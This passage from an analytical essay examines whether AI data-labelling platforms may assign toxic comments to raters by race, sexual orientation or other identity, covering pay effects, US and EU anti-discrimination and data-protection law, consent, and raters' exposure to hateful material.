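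| Assignment | Each LGBTQ rater earns | Each other rater earns |
|---|---|---|
| Random | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| LGBTQ raters get all comments about LGBTQ people and an equal share of the rest | $78.06 | $22.50 |
| LGBTQ raters get all comments about LGBTQ people and nothing else | $55.56 | $23.56 |

Routing raises a few raters' income a lot and lowers many others' a little. Defenders can add that minority raters often lose work under the usual system, since platforms favour raters who seldom disagree with the majority. But the losses grow if the platform also routes comments about race, religion and gender. If it routed 40% of all comments, a rater who belonged to none of the targeted groups would lose 40% of their income. Routing is also a strange way to compensate people for discrimination, because the gains depend on how much other people talk about their group. Gay raters would earn more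 in a month when attacks on gay people increased, while members of a small minority that nobody mentions would earn nothing extra.

### Equal pay and equal volume

In the earlier cost estimates, an in-group rating costs 10 or 25 cents and an out-group rating costs 5. If the difference pays for recruitment, all raters can still earn the same. If it goes to the in-group raters, the platform is paying people different rates for the same task because of their identity. It could avoid this by paying all raters more for upsetting material.

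Giving every rater the same amount of work is harder. In the example, everyone would give 500 ratings, so the 45 LGBTQ raters could supply 22,500. That would cover only 4,500 of the 10,000 comments about LGBTQ people, even if those raters rated nothing else. The platform would have to leave more than half of these comments to other raters, or recruit until LGBTQ people made up a tenth of its workforce. Everyone would earn $25 either way, but LGBTQ raters would spend all their time on remarks about people like themselves, while the others would rate a mix of comments.

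In *Knight v. Nassau County Civil Service Commission* (1981), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled that a county had acted unlawfully by giving a Black employee a job against his wishes in the belief that his race specially qualified him for it. The ruling applied even if the county meant well. The employee, James Knight, wrote civil service exams for the county, which is on Long Island. In 1973 it moved him to a programme to attract minority applicants, apparently because it thought he would have a better rapport with them than a white employee would. His salary and benefits stayed the same, but he found the assignment racist and demeaning.

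### Valuing experience or sorting by race

Supporters of routing might answer that they value a rater's lived experience, much as an employer values a second language. That is true only if the platform selects for the experience regardless of race. If it wants raters who recognise coded insults, it should accept a white rater who knows them and reject a Black rater who doesn't. A platform that does neither is sorting by race, even if its reason is experience. Goyal and colleagues acknowledged this when they called identity a proxy for expertise.

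Employers often use proxies such as degrees, which are a rough sign of ability and exclude capable people who never went to university. Race differs from a degree because people can't earn it through study, and because employers have long used it to keep people out of work. Using race as a proxy is easier to defend when the relevant experience itself depends on identity. A white rater may have read a lot of anti-Black abuse without ever having been its target, though a Black rater won't necessarily have been targeted either.

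The argument from authority avoids this problem because it doesn't treat identity as a sign of anything else. But a community's right to set the standard doesn't entitle its members to all the paid work of applying it. The community can write the definition of harm for others to apply without anyone losing an assignment.

### Ferrill v. Parker Group

The closest precedent for routing by race is *Ferrill v. The Parker Group Inc* (1999), decided by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The Parker Group, a telemarketing company, phoned people on behalf of political candidates to urge them to vote. For about a tenth of these calls, Black employees phoned Black voters and white employees phoned white voters, using different scripts. The company did this only when a client asked. It also put the two groups of callers in separate rooms, which made them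 easier to supervise.

Shirley Ferrill, a Black woman, worked there as a temporary caller from September to November 1994, mainly on Jim Folsom's campaign for governor of Alabama. The company laid her off after the election, and she sued over both the layoff and the assignment. She lost the layoff claim because the work had run out. The trial court ruled in her favour on the assignment claim without a trial, because the company admitted that it had assigned calls and scripts by race.

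Ferrill sued under section 1981, a federal law that gives everyone in the United States the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". The law prohibits only intentional discrimination, and the trial court had found no evidence of racial hostility. The appeals court held that discrimination can be intentional without ill will, because the law requires only that the decision was based on race. It relied on a 1987 Supreme Court case in which a union was held liable for failing to press its Black members' complaints of discrimination, even though nothing suggested that the union was hostile to Black people.

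The clients' wishes did not excuse the company either. In *Ferrill v. Parker Group, Inc* (1997), the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama held the company liable for going along with candidates who "perhaps knew better or should have known better" than to ask. A labelling vendor could be in the same position if an AI company asked it for Black raters.

A jury awarded Ferrill $500 in compensation and $4,000 in punitive damages. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the compensation, partly because she had testified that the separate rooms and the division of work by race humiliated her. It reversed the punitive damages because they require malice or reckless indifference to someone's rights, and the company had shown neither. A platform that matched raters by race with good intentions might also avoid punitive damages, but it would have a harder time denying recklessness if its lawyers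 had warned it about this case.

Ferrill was one of the matched workers, so routing could lead to claims from a Black rater who objects to being assigned racist comments because of her race, as well as from a white rater who wanted the work.

### Contractors and agency workers

The appeals court noted that Ferrill's employer was a temporary placement agency, so she could not sue the Parker Group under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination. The trial court had described her as the company's own temporary employee and observed only that she had not invoked Title VII. Who employs a worker matters for the many raters who work through a vendor or as freelancers.

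Title VII protects employees and job applicants, and applies to staffing agencies as well as to employers with at least 15 employees. A rater on a vendor's payroll could therefore sue the vendor. A freelancer generally can't use Title VII, but section 1981 covers contracts of all kinds. In 2024 the same appeals court applied section 1981 outside employment, ruling that a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women was probably unlawful. But section 1981 protects people "within the jurisdiction of the United States", so it probably doesn't help raters who live and work abroad.

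The two laws also cover different identities, and only some of those identities come with a possible defence:

| What the platform sorts by | Title VII | Section 1981 | Occupational-qualification defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes | None |
| National origin | Yes | Only where it amounts to ancestry or ethnicity | Very narrow |
| Religion | Yes | No | Very narrow |
| Sex | Yes | No | Very narrow |

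Sexual orientation belongs in the last row because the Supreme Court held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that firing someone for being gay is a form of sex discrimination. A straight freelancer who lost work to gay raters would therefore have no claim under either law, while a straight employee of a vendor might have one. The Americans with Disabilities Act does not let people sue for being passed over because they have no disability, so a project about images of blind people could reserve its work for blind raters with much less legal risk.

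### Why race has no exception

Title VII lets an employer require a particular sex, religion or national origin where it is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the business reasonably needs it to operate normally. Courts have read this exception very narrowly, usually asking whether all or nearly all of the excluded people would be unable to do the job. A platform that gave comments about Muslims only to Muslim raters would have trouble showing that nearly all other raters couldn't do the work, because in-group and out-group judgements overlap so much.

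Congress left race off the list, and courts have concluded that it did so deliberately. In the 1964 debate on the law, two senators explained that a director could ask for an actor with the physical appearance of a Black man but could not restrict the part by race. The Eleventh Circuit applied the same distinction to telephone calls, reasoning that the Parker Group could lawfully have matched callers to voters by accent, speech pattern or dialect, as long as it did not use race to do so.

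Goyal and colleagues recruited African American raters partly because they wanted people likely to speak African American English. A dialect test would have measured that ability directly and admitted any white rater who had it. A test can still be challenged under Title VII if it screens out one group much more than others, but the employer can defend it as related to the job. An employer that openly selects by race can't use that defence.

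Employers may sometimes consider race in an affirmative action plan that remedies past discrimination. The court rejected this defence for the Parker Group because the company had matched callers to voters based on a stereotype about whom Black voters would respond to, not to correct an imbalance in its workforce. Routing annotation tasks by identity is meant to improve or legitimise labels rather than to remedy past discrimination, so the defence would probably fail for the same reason.

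In *Wittmer v. Peters* (1996), the Seventh Circuit accepted a job-related reason for choosing someone by race, which courts have rarely done. Illinois had opened a prison boot camp where officers treated inmates as drill sergeants treat recruits. The state appointed a Black man as lieutenant although he had ranked 42nd in the test for the job, and three white officers who had ranked third, sixth and eighth sued. About 68% of the inmates were Black, but without his appointment less than 6% of the security staff would have been. Prison experts said that Black inmates were unlikely to accept such harsh treatment unless some of those in authority were Black. The white officers' experts did not rebut this, and the court ruled for the state.

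The court kept the exception narrow. It required evidence of real need, wrote that "common sense is not enough", and did not allow the state to match the racial makeup of the staff to that of the inmates. The officers had sued state officials under the Constitution, which permits racial classifications by government in a few extreme circumstances, so the case did not create an exception to Title VII for private companies. The Eleventh Circuit considered the decision in Ferrill's case and declined to adopt a similar exception.

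A public employer that assigns staff by race can lose in court even if it claims an emergency. In 1997, after white officers tortured Abner Louima, a Black man, in a Brooklyn police station, New York City moved 26 Black and Black-Hispanic officers into the precinct to calm the neighbourhood. In *Patrolmen's Benevolent Association v. City of New York* (2002), the Second Circuit upheld awards of $50,000 to each of 24 officers. Several testified that residents had insulted them rather than welcoming them. Their expert, a sociologist and former officer, said that cultural similarities such as language skills mattered more than race, and suggested that the city could have offered incentives to volunteers.

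A state university that wanted to assign comments to raters by race would need evidence at least as strong as the boot camp's. Its experts would also face opposition, which the boot camp's experts did not. A rater who sued could cite the small average differences in Goyal and colleagues' experiment and the weak predictions that Orlikowski and colleagues got from demographic details.

### When the rater's opinion is the product

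None of these rulings concerned data labelling, so they can be applied to raters only by analogy. The analogy is closest when a platform assigns comments to in-group raters because it thinks they know more. Knight's employer made the same assumption about him, and the Second Circuit rejected it even though he kept his pay and grade.

It is weaker when a project studies how a group reacts. The Parker Group needed callers who could persuade Black voters, and a white caller might have done that well. A project that studies how Black readers feel about a comment needs their reactions, just as a pollster studying women's views on a policy needs women's answers. This doesn't assume that Black readers judge better than anyone else. A white rater could pass a test of dialect or slang, but their own reaction still wouldn't be a Black reader's reaction.

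This is a good moral argument for treating such projects differently, but it may not help much in court. Neither Title VII nor section 1981 has an exception for cases in which race is indispensable to the work. A white rater could truthfully argue that the platform had refused to contract with them because of race. The platform's best reply might be that it was running a survey and not hiring anyone.

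Ordinary practice gives that reply some support. Researchers often recruit paid participants by sex or race, and federal law requires clinical research funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women and members of minority groups. But research work can also resemble a job. Goyal and colleagues bought hundreds of thousands of ratings through a vendor that tested applicants first. If an AI company bought the same ratings every month to train a commercial filter, it would be hard to call the raters survey participants. A one-off study that asks women and men for their reactions, like the one by Duan and colleagues, is much less like employment.

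A company might also argue that choosing raters is a form of speech. The Parker Group argued that candidates had a First Amendment right to choose race-matched calls as their means of political expression, but it raised the point too late for the Eleventh Circuit to consider. In the 2024 case about grants for Black women's businesses, the same court rejected the argument that the contest was protected expression. A company that labels comments for a filter seems to have an even weaker claim than a political campaign.

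Jury learning carries less legal risk because the matching happens after the raters have done their work, so nobody loses an assignment because of race. The risk returns if the platform reserves places for particular groups to get enough raters from each.

### The EEOC's position since 2025

In March 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, issued two documents on diversity programmes. Paretti explains in *EEOC and Department of Justice Issue Technical Assistance on DEI* that the agency's head could issue them without a vote because they only apply existing policy. They do not bind courts, but they indicate which practices the agency is likely to pursue.

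The longer document, whose main points FEDweek reproduces, lists "job duties or work assignments" among the decisions that an employer may not base on race or sex, even in part. It also states that "client or customer preference is not a defense to race or color discrimination", and that a general interest in diversity is not a defense. The shorter document, the EEOC's *What To Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work*, says that separating employees by race for training can be unlawful even if each group gets the same resources. A platform that kept separate pools for Black and white raters could not defend the separation by showing that both groups got equal pay and equal amounts of work.

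Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis*, a worker who brings a claim under Title VII needs to show only "some harm" to the terms or conditions of employment. The New York officers had to show a materially adverse change, and only one of the 24 won under Title VII. He had specialised in domestic violence cases and could not get that work in his new precinct. A rater who lost a tenth of their assignments would have a good chance of meeting the lower standard.

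Asking raters about their identity is also risky if the answers affect selection. CAPLAW's *New EEOC Technical Assistance on DEI in the Workplace* (2025) cites older EEOC advice that employers who need such data should keep it separate from the information they use to judge applicants, for instance on a tear-off sheet. A project can follow this advice if it records identity only to report who its raters were, but not if it uses the answers to assign work.

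The agency's position hardened in 2026. In February its chair wrote to the heads of 500 of the country's largest employers, reminding them of their duties under Title VII, although the EEOC (2026) press release still describes the agency's educational material on diversity programmes as non-binding. On 30 June the agency withdrew its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Paretti and Goldstein write in *EEOC Rescinds Guidance on Permissible Affirmative Action* that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith. They add that the withdrawal does not overturn the Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary affirmative action plans.

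The change of administration does not explain all of this. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) records that in April 2024, under President Biden, the EEOC settled a complaint that an employer had given drivers different routes and heavier dock work because of their race. A later administration might take less interest in diversity programmes, but Title VII, section 1981 and the rulings on Knight and Ferrill would still apply.

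### Occupational requirements in European law

European Union law does allow a defence for race. Directive 2000/43 covers racial and ethnic origin, and Directive 2000/78 covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Article 4 of each lets member states allow employers to treat people differently because of a characteristic related to one of these grounds. The characteristic must be a "genuine and determining occupational requirement" because of the nature or context of the work, the employer's aim must be legitimate, and the requirement must be proportionate. A 2006 directive has a similar rule for sex.

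The exception is still meant for very limited circumstances. In the 2017 *Bougnaoui* case, a customer objected to an engineer wearing an Islamic headscarf. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a requirement must follow objectively from the work, so an employer can't rely on a customer's wishes. An AI company's request for gay raters would not be enough for a vendor in Europe either.

The vendor would have to explain why the task needs gay raters. If the label is meant to record how gay readers react to the library comment, the task arguably requires gay raters, and a court might accept that. If the label is meant to record whether the comment breaks a written rule, the vendor would have to explain why training, a knowledge test or advice from a few gay raters would not be enough. The evidence that identity barely predicts individual judgements would weaken the vendor's case.

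Freelance raters have more protection in Europe in one respect. Both directives cover access to self-employment, and in 2023 the Court of Justice applied Directive 2000/78 to a freelance video editor in Poland. He said the public broadcaster had stopped giving him work after he and his partner posted a music video promoting tolerance of same-sex couples. A straight freelancer in the EU who lost labelling work to gay raters could therefore bring a claim that a freelancer in the United States could not bring under Title VII or section 1981, but the platform could try to justify requiring gay raters.

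## Consent, disclosure and exposure to hateful material

Even where the law lets a platform assign comments by identity, raters may agree to some parts of the arrangement but not others. One gay man may tell a platform his orientation so that researchers can report who labelled their data, but not want it to affect which comments he is assigned. Another may be glad to rate remarks about gay weddings, but not a steady supply of abuse. A lesbian may be willing to read anti-gay abuse in an ordinary mix of comments, but not want a company to keep a record of her sexuality. A platform that assigns work by identity therefore needs three separate consents from raters: to disclose their identity, to receive work because of it, and to read attacks on people who share it.

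### One tick-box for three questions

A sign-up form might offer a single box: "I identify as LGBTQ+ and am happy to join projects relevant to my background." Someone who ticks it has disclosed an identity and arguably agreed to let it influence their assignments. But a "relevant project" could be a survey about holidays. Nothing in the sentence mentions abuse, or who will keep the answer. Separate questions would need separate information, and a refusal would have a different result for each:

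| Consent | What the rater needs to know first | What should follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| To disclose an identity | Who keeps the record, and whether published data will include it | The rater stays eligible for ordinary work |
| To receive work because of it | Which tasks the answer brings or rules out | The rater gets the same mix as everyone else |
| To read attacks on the group | How many to expect and how severe they are | The rater gets other tasks at the same pay |

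In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) discussed warnings about harmful content with 11 crowd workers, 15 people who design tasks and 3 platform employees. Few workers could remember a platform asking, when they joined, whether they would accept sensitive material. The researchers showed them a yes-or-no question with a disclaimer that the platform couldn't fully shield people who answered no. One worker thought people who answered no should not be shown such material at all. A product manager said such a question gives the company "some cover".

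Another worker thought a general question might be acceptable even if some explicit material got through. But this worker said that if the platform asked specifically about racist content, it would be more important to respect the answer, because racist content had harmed them personally. Identity routing depends on specific questions like this.

*Locating Risk* (2025), based on interviews with 23 task designers, reports that they lack standard workflows and clear guidance. As a result, it is unclear how consistently they use content warnings and consent forms.

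*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, a study of reclaimed slurs, came closer to asking separate questions. Its preliminary survey screened out anyone uncomfortable with the task, and raters could withdraw at any time. Of the 54 people who answered the survey, 5 declined to label posts and another 8 opted out when the researchers invited them to start. Fifty were willing to give an interview, so at least one person would talk to the researchers but not label posts, a difference that a single checkbox would have hidden. Opting out was also fairly easy, since participants stood to lose a $45 gift card rather than a regular income.

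Refusing a task can reveal a rater's identity. If a platform offers separate filters for racist, antisemitic and anti-gay posts, a rater who blocks only the anti-gay ones gives the platform a clue to their identity. A single filter for all sensitive content reveals less, but one task designer whom Qian and colleagues interviewed pointed out that it would also hide tasks a worker would find acceptable. Letting raters skip any comment without giving a reason avoids both problems, provided the platform doesn't count skips against them or use the skips to profile them.

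### When refusing costs money

In the earlier pay example, LGBTQ raters who received all comments about LGBTQ people and an equal share of the rest earned $78.06 each, of which $55.56 came from the routed comments. A rater who refuses those comments and gets nothing in their place loses 71% of that income. If the platform sends LGBTQ raters only comments about LGBTQ people, a rater who refuses them earns nothing.

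Supporters of routing might reply that in the first case the rater still earns $22.50, as much as a straight rater, so the platform has made an offer rather than a threat. That reply is fair when the routed work is extra, less convincing once a rater relies on the higher income, and fails when LGBTQ raters can get no other work.

Three workers in Qian and colleagues' study preferred to decide on each task from its warning rather than use a filter, because a filter might reduce the number of tasks they saw. Another would accept less work to protect their mental health. Platform workers may also fear that a refusal will count against them. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that platform drivers in a dozen countries accepted rides they thought unsafe because turning them down could lower their ratings. Raters face less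 physical danger, but platforms also give them scores that affect their future work.

### How much more a routed rater reads

Suppose a platform has 1,000 raters and wants five ratings for each of 10,000 comments about LGBTQ people, or 50,000 judgements. Under random assignment, each rater makes 50. If 4.5% of the raters are LGBTQ and the platform sends them all the comments, 45 people make about 1,111 judgements each. In general, routing multiplies a group member's exposure by

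1 / p

where p is the group's share of the raters. The smallest groups therefore carry the heaviest load:

| Group's share of 1,000 raters | Judgements each, random assignment | Judgements each, routed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (women, for example) | 50 | 100 |
| 13.4% (African Americans) | 50 | 373 |
| 4.5% (LGBTQ people) | 50 | 1,111 |

If 30% of the comments are hostile, each LGBTQ rater reads about 333 hostile comments instead of 15. Reserving two in five places for LGBTQ raters would reduce each one's total from 1,111 judgements to 444.

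At 30 seconds per comment, 1,111 judgements take a little over nine hours, compared with 25 minutes for 50. Many people could bear that as a single job, but a large platform might receive 10,000 such comments every day. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), a survey of research on replying to hate speech, repeats earlier advice that raters should spend no more than three hours a day on hateful material. Under that limit, the platform would need 139 LGBTQ raters, three times as many as it has.

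Opt-outs protect the people who use them but can leave more work for those who remain. About a quarter of the people who answered the slur survey opted out before the task. If 11 of the 45 LGBTQ raters did the same, the other 34 would each have to make about 1,470 judgements. A rater who knows this may feel obliged to continue for the sake of colleagues. The platform can prevent that by limiting how many judgements each person makes and buying fewer in-group ratings when people drop out. With a limit of 200 judgements each, the 45 raters could label 1,800 of the 10,000 comments.

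### Evidence of distress

Qian and colleagues cite studies that found burnout, anxiety, depression and sometimes post-traumatic stress disorder among people who review harmful material. Full-time moderators may receive training or counselling from their employer, but crowd workers often do similar work alone.

There is less evidence about hate speech specifically. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reported no known earlier studies of how frequent exposure affects raters. It relied on research linking constant exposure to low self-esteem and symptoms of trauma in people who experience hate speech. It also noted that the DSM-5, a standard psychiatric manual, recognises that repeated indirect exposure to traumatic material can cause post-traumatic stress disorder. But this covers only details of death, serious injury or sexual violence,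 so most insults would not qualify, even in large numbers.

The evidence about raters who read attacks on their own group consists mostly of individual accounts. In Munir and colleagues' experiment, some raters told a chatbot about discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. The researchers had instructed the chatbot not to press people who gave short answers on sensitive subjects. They describe the emotional work as a burden on workers, but they did not measure distress, so the experiment can't show whether raters with relevant experience suffered more than the others.

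Annotators who share an identity with the people targeted by hateful material may find it more distressing to label. Díaz and colleagues give a worked example in which a project deliberately includes people who are more vulnerable to online abuse. The experience that helps them recognise abuse could also make the work more painful. But people who have often met an insult may have learned to ignore it. Some of the people whom Qian and colleagues interviewed said they had become used to harmful content, and one task designer worried that the work is numbing. A numb rater may feel less distress but also miss more of the abuse they were chosen to recognise.

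A fair comparison would randomly assign in-group raters to read either attacks on their own group or equally hostile attacks on another group, then ask how they felt that evening and a week later. Even if both kinds hurt equally, routing comments to the targeted group could do more harm overall. If harm grows faster than the number of comments a person reads, 45 people reading 1,111 each will suffer more in total than 1,000 people reading 50 each. If people adapt quickly, the total could be smaller, but the targeted group would still bear all of it.

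The usual precautions are daily limits, regular breaks, meetings where annotators can raise problems, and an explanation of how the work helps society. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* calls such measures "enough to safeguard the annotators' mental health". That claim is too confident, because the measures spread exposure out without reducing it. They also suit small teams better than crowdsourcing, since a freelancer who finds tasks through an app may have no one to meet with.

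### The safeguards in the rater-pool experiment

Goyal and colleagues took more precautions than many projects. They had the labels pseudonymised, limited the share of toxic comments, gave raters a chatroom for support, and told them that they had been assigned to a pool based on their identity. They also asked the vendor to explain that the work was a study, so that raters could consent to their labels being used for research. The vendor assured the researchers that it paid raters at least the local minimum wage.

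Raters can be told why they are in a pool without being asked whether they want to be there. The list of safeguards doesn't include a way to refuse the identity-based pool and still get other work. The consent it mentions concerns how researchers would use the labels afterwards.

The limit on toxic comments also protects raters less than it seems to. It caps the proportion of comments that Perspective scored above 0.6, not the number each person reads. If a pool's 127,500 ratings came from 100 members, each would have rated 1,275 comments, including about 380 above the threshold. Perspective also gave low scores to some comments that in-group raters found offensive. All five African American raters called the remark about the killer's race toxic, but it scored only 0.38 and so counted towards the 70% of comments treated as milder. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the tool makes mistakes.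 An automatic limit is most likely to miss coded insults, which are the main reason for routing comments to in-group raters.

Pseudonyms give some protection, but the published dataset separates the labels by pool, so anyone who links a pseudonym in the LGBTQ pool to a real person learns something about that person's sexuality or gender. More detailed profiles increase the risk, because a colleague who knew that someone with a rare profile had taken part could easily find that person's answers.

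### Identity data under the GDPR

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs or sexual orientation. Processing includes storing an annotator's answer about their identity and using it to assign work. A person's sex is not on the list, so a project that recruits women faces fewer restrictions than one that recruits lesbians.

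One exception allows an organisation to process such data with the person's explicit consent for a stated purpose, and the person must be free to refuse or withdraw consent later. Other exceptions cover duties under employment law, substantial public interests and scientific research, but these generally need a basis in EU or national law. A university that studies how gay readers react to comments might rely on the research exception, but a company that buys labels for a commercial filter would find that harder and would probably depend on consent.

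Recital 39 of the EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive states that platform workers' consent to the processing of their personal data "cannot be assumed to be freely given", since many can't refuse without harming their contractual relationship. It adds that platforms should therefore not process this data on the basis of consent. Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before a directive's articles, guide courts but do not create obligations by themselves, and no article of the directive repeats this one. Still, a platform that relied on a consent tick-box to record which workers are gay would have to explain why the recital didn't apply to it.

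### Does declared identity escape the directive's ban?

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (EUR-Lex, 2024) regulates the software that platforms use to manage people. Its articles cover work that people do in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters, and its data rules protect freelancers as well as employees. A labelling platform that uses software to choose who sees which comment would normally meet the directive's definition of a platform, but a vendor whose managers assign every task themselves might not.

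Article 7 prohibits these systems from processing personal data "to infer" a worker's ethnic origin, migration status, religion, disability or sexual orientation, among other things. The ban applies from the start of recruitment and plainly covers a system that infers a rater's ethnicity from a surname or sexual orientation from past labels.

If the rater has answered a question about sexual orientation, however, the software only looks up the answer, which Article 7 does not prohibit on the ordinary meaning of "infer". The list of prohibitions also distinguishes between processing "any personal data on" emotional states and processing data "to infer" ethnicity or sexual orientation. That difference suggests that declared identity falls outside the ban, although someone could argue that the ban should cover it because its purpose is to stop software from sorting workers by sensitive traits.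 Processing declared identity still needs a lawful ground under the GDPR.

Under the rule, a platform could not have software fill in missing answers or treat a rater who blocks antisemitic posts as probably Jewish. A test of whether someone understands African American English measures a skill, but using the result to guess the person's race would also break the rule.

Some protective measures could also break Article 7. It bars automated systems from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state, so a platform could not use software to monitor raters' messages for signs of distress. It also bars such systems from processing workers' private conversations, which would limit what a platform could do with the messages in a support chatroom. Munir and colleagues suggest that a platform could run their conversation about lived experience once and reuse the resulting summary for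 later tasks. In the EU, keeping such an automated account of a worker's background and feelings would be hard to reconcile with the ban.

### What a platform must assess and disclose

The directive treats automated processing of workers' data as likely to create a high risk. Under Article 8, a platform carrying out the required impact assessment must ask workers and their representatives for their views and give the representatives the finished assessment. For identity routing, the assessment should include the calculation above, because a rater can't judge the arrangement without knowing whether it means 50 comments or 1,111.

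Article 9 of the directive requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their automated decisions, their relative importance and how a worker's personal data affect the result. A platform would have to tell gay raters that their answer about sexual orientation influences which comments they receive. Platforms must give workers this information by their first working day, and before any change that affects working conditions. They must tell applicants about any automated system used in recruitment before the process starts.

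Article 11 would also let raters ask for an explanation of an automated decision. Every two years, platforms must evaluate how such decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, and change or stop a system if they find a high risk of discrimination. Article 12 adds a duty to evaluate and prevent psychosocial risks, but only for workers who have an employment relationship or are legally deemed to have one, so it would not protect freelancers who read the same abuse.

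### Four countries met the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met some of the requirements. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

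The European Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Countries that act late risk fines. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a whistleblower directive. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws.

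A directive requires governments to pass laws, so a rater in Germany generally can't yet enforce Article 7 against a private platform. The GDPR already applies throughout the EU, and regulators have punished automated management without waiting for the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems.

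### When a false answer brings work

Disclosing the assignment criteria helps honest raters decide whether to take part, but it also tells dishonest ones which answer to give. Even a little dishonesty can fill a small group's pool with outsiders. Let p be the group's share of all raters and f the share of other raters who falsely claim to belong to it. If every real member declares the identity, the false share of the pool is

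(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

The table shows the result for three groups.

| Group's share of all raters | If 1% of others lie | If 2% lie | If 5% lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 13.4% | 6% | 11% | 24% |
| 4.5% | 18% | 30% | 51% |

If 45 of 1,000 raters were LGBTQ and one in twenty of the others falsely claimed to be, the pool of LGBTQ raters would gain about 48 people who were not. If half of the LGBTQ raters also kept their identity private, 68% of the pool would not be LGBTQ.

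False claims of identity could weaken the labels considerably. In the invented example, 90% of in-group raters and 30% of out-group raters would call the insult toxic. If half of the supposed in-group pool were outsiders who rated the insult honestly, a majority of five raters would call it toxic 68% of the time instead of 99%. False claims might therefore hide a real difference between groups, and could have contributed to the small average differences that Goyal and colleagues found. Outsiders who exaggerated offence to seem convincing would have the opposite effect.

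Munir and colleagues chose raters by the answers on their Prolific profiles, then asked them about their connection to the subject. The two sets of answers matched for 97 of 104 people. All seven mismatches were people who were in the group without relevant experience according to their profiles, but who later reported direct personal experience. Five of them were judging posts about religion, where the researchers had checked profiles only for a minority faith and then asked a broader question. These mismatches don't look like lies told to get work, because the study recruited both groups. But 93% agreement doesn't prove honesty, since someone who lied on the profile could repeat the lie.

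Checking raters' claims about their identity more thoroughly would often do more harm than accepting some false ones. No document proves that someone is gay. A platform could ask for photographs with a partner or search the rater's social media accounts, but that would humiliate honest people and exclude anyone who is single or not publicly out. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice barred asylum authorities from accepting intimate evidence of an applicant's homosexuality. Platforms hiring for labelling work have a much weaker reason to ask for such evidence than asylum authorities do, because an asylum applicant's safety can depend on being believed.

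Software is a poor alternative. A system that flags a rater as "probably not Black" based on their writing or past labels is inferring ethnic origin, which Article 7 prohibits even if the aim is to catch fraud. It would also remove real members of the group who disagree with the majority. The directive's recitals allow for biometric checks that the person using an account is its registered owner, where other law permits them. Such a check might catch a borrowed account, but it would not show whether the owner belongs to the group.

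Removing the reward for lying would be better. If raters get the same pay and amount of work whatever identity they declare, lying changes which comments they rate but earns them no extra money. The platform can also ask raters about their identities well before it has a particular project to fill, as long as it explains how it may use the answers. Neither measure stops someone who lies to influence the labels.

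### Consent on behalf of a community

A gay rater's consent to reading abuse doesn't cover the other people whom the labels will affect. If five gay raters call a use of "queer" toxic, a classifier may learn to remove posts by thousands of people who use the word about themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* needed only its participants' own opinions, which they could agree to share.

In their documentation template, Díaz and colleagues ask dataset builders whether the communities that a model may affect are represented among the raters. This is useful to know, but representation does not mean that those communities approve of the model, and some members might object to its existence. Raters who explain a coded or reclaimed term also share knowledge that belongs to other people, and a hostile government could use their labels to find members of the group.

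Some communities have institutions that can give or refuse permission. In 2002 the Navajo Nation, which has an elected government, placed a moratorium on genetic research within its jurisdiction. LGBTQ people, women and Muslims have no comparable body. An advocacy organisation can approve a definition of harm or negotiate the right to inspect a classifier, but it speaks only for its members, and another organisation may disagree. The consultation that the Platform Work Directive requires would not fill this gap, because it covers the people who do the labelling, not the people the labels are about.

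A community's approval cannot replace an individual's consent. Even if every LGBTQ organisation in a country endorsed a project, a gay rater could still refuse to read the comments.
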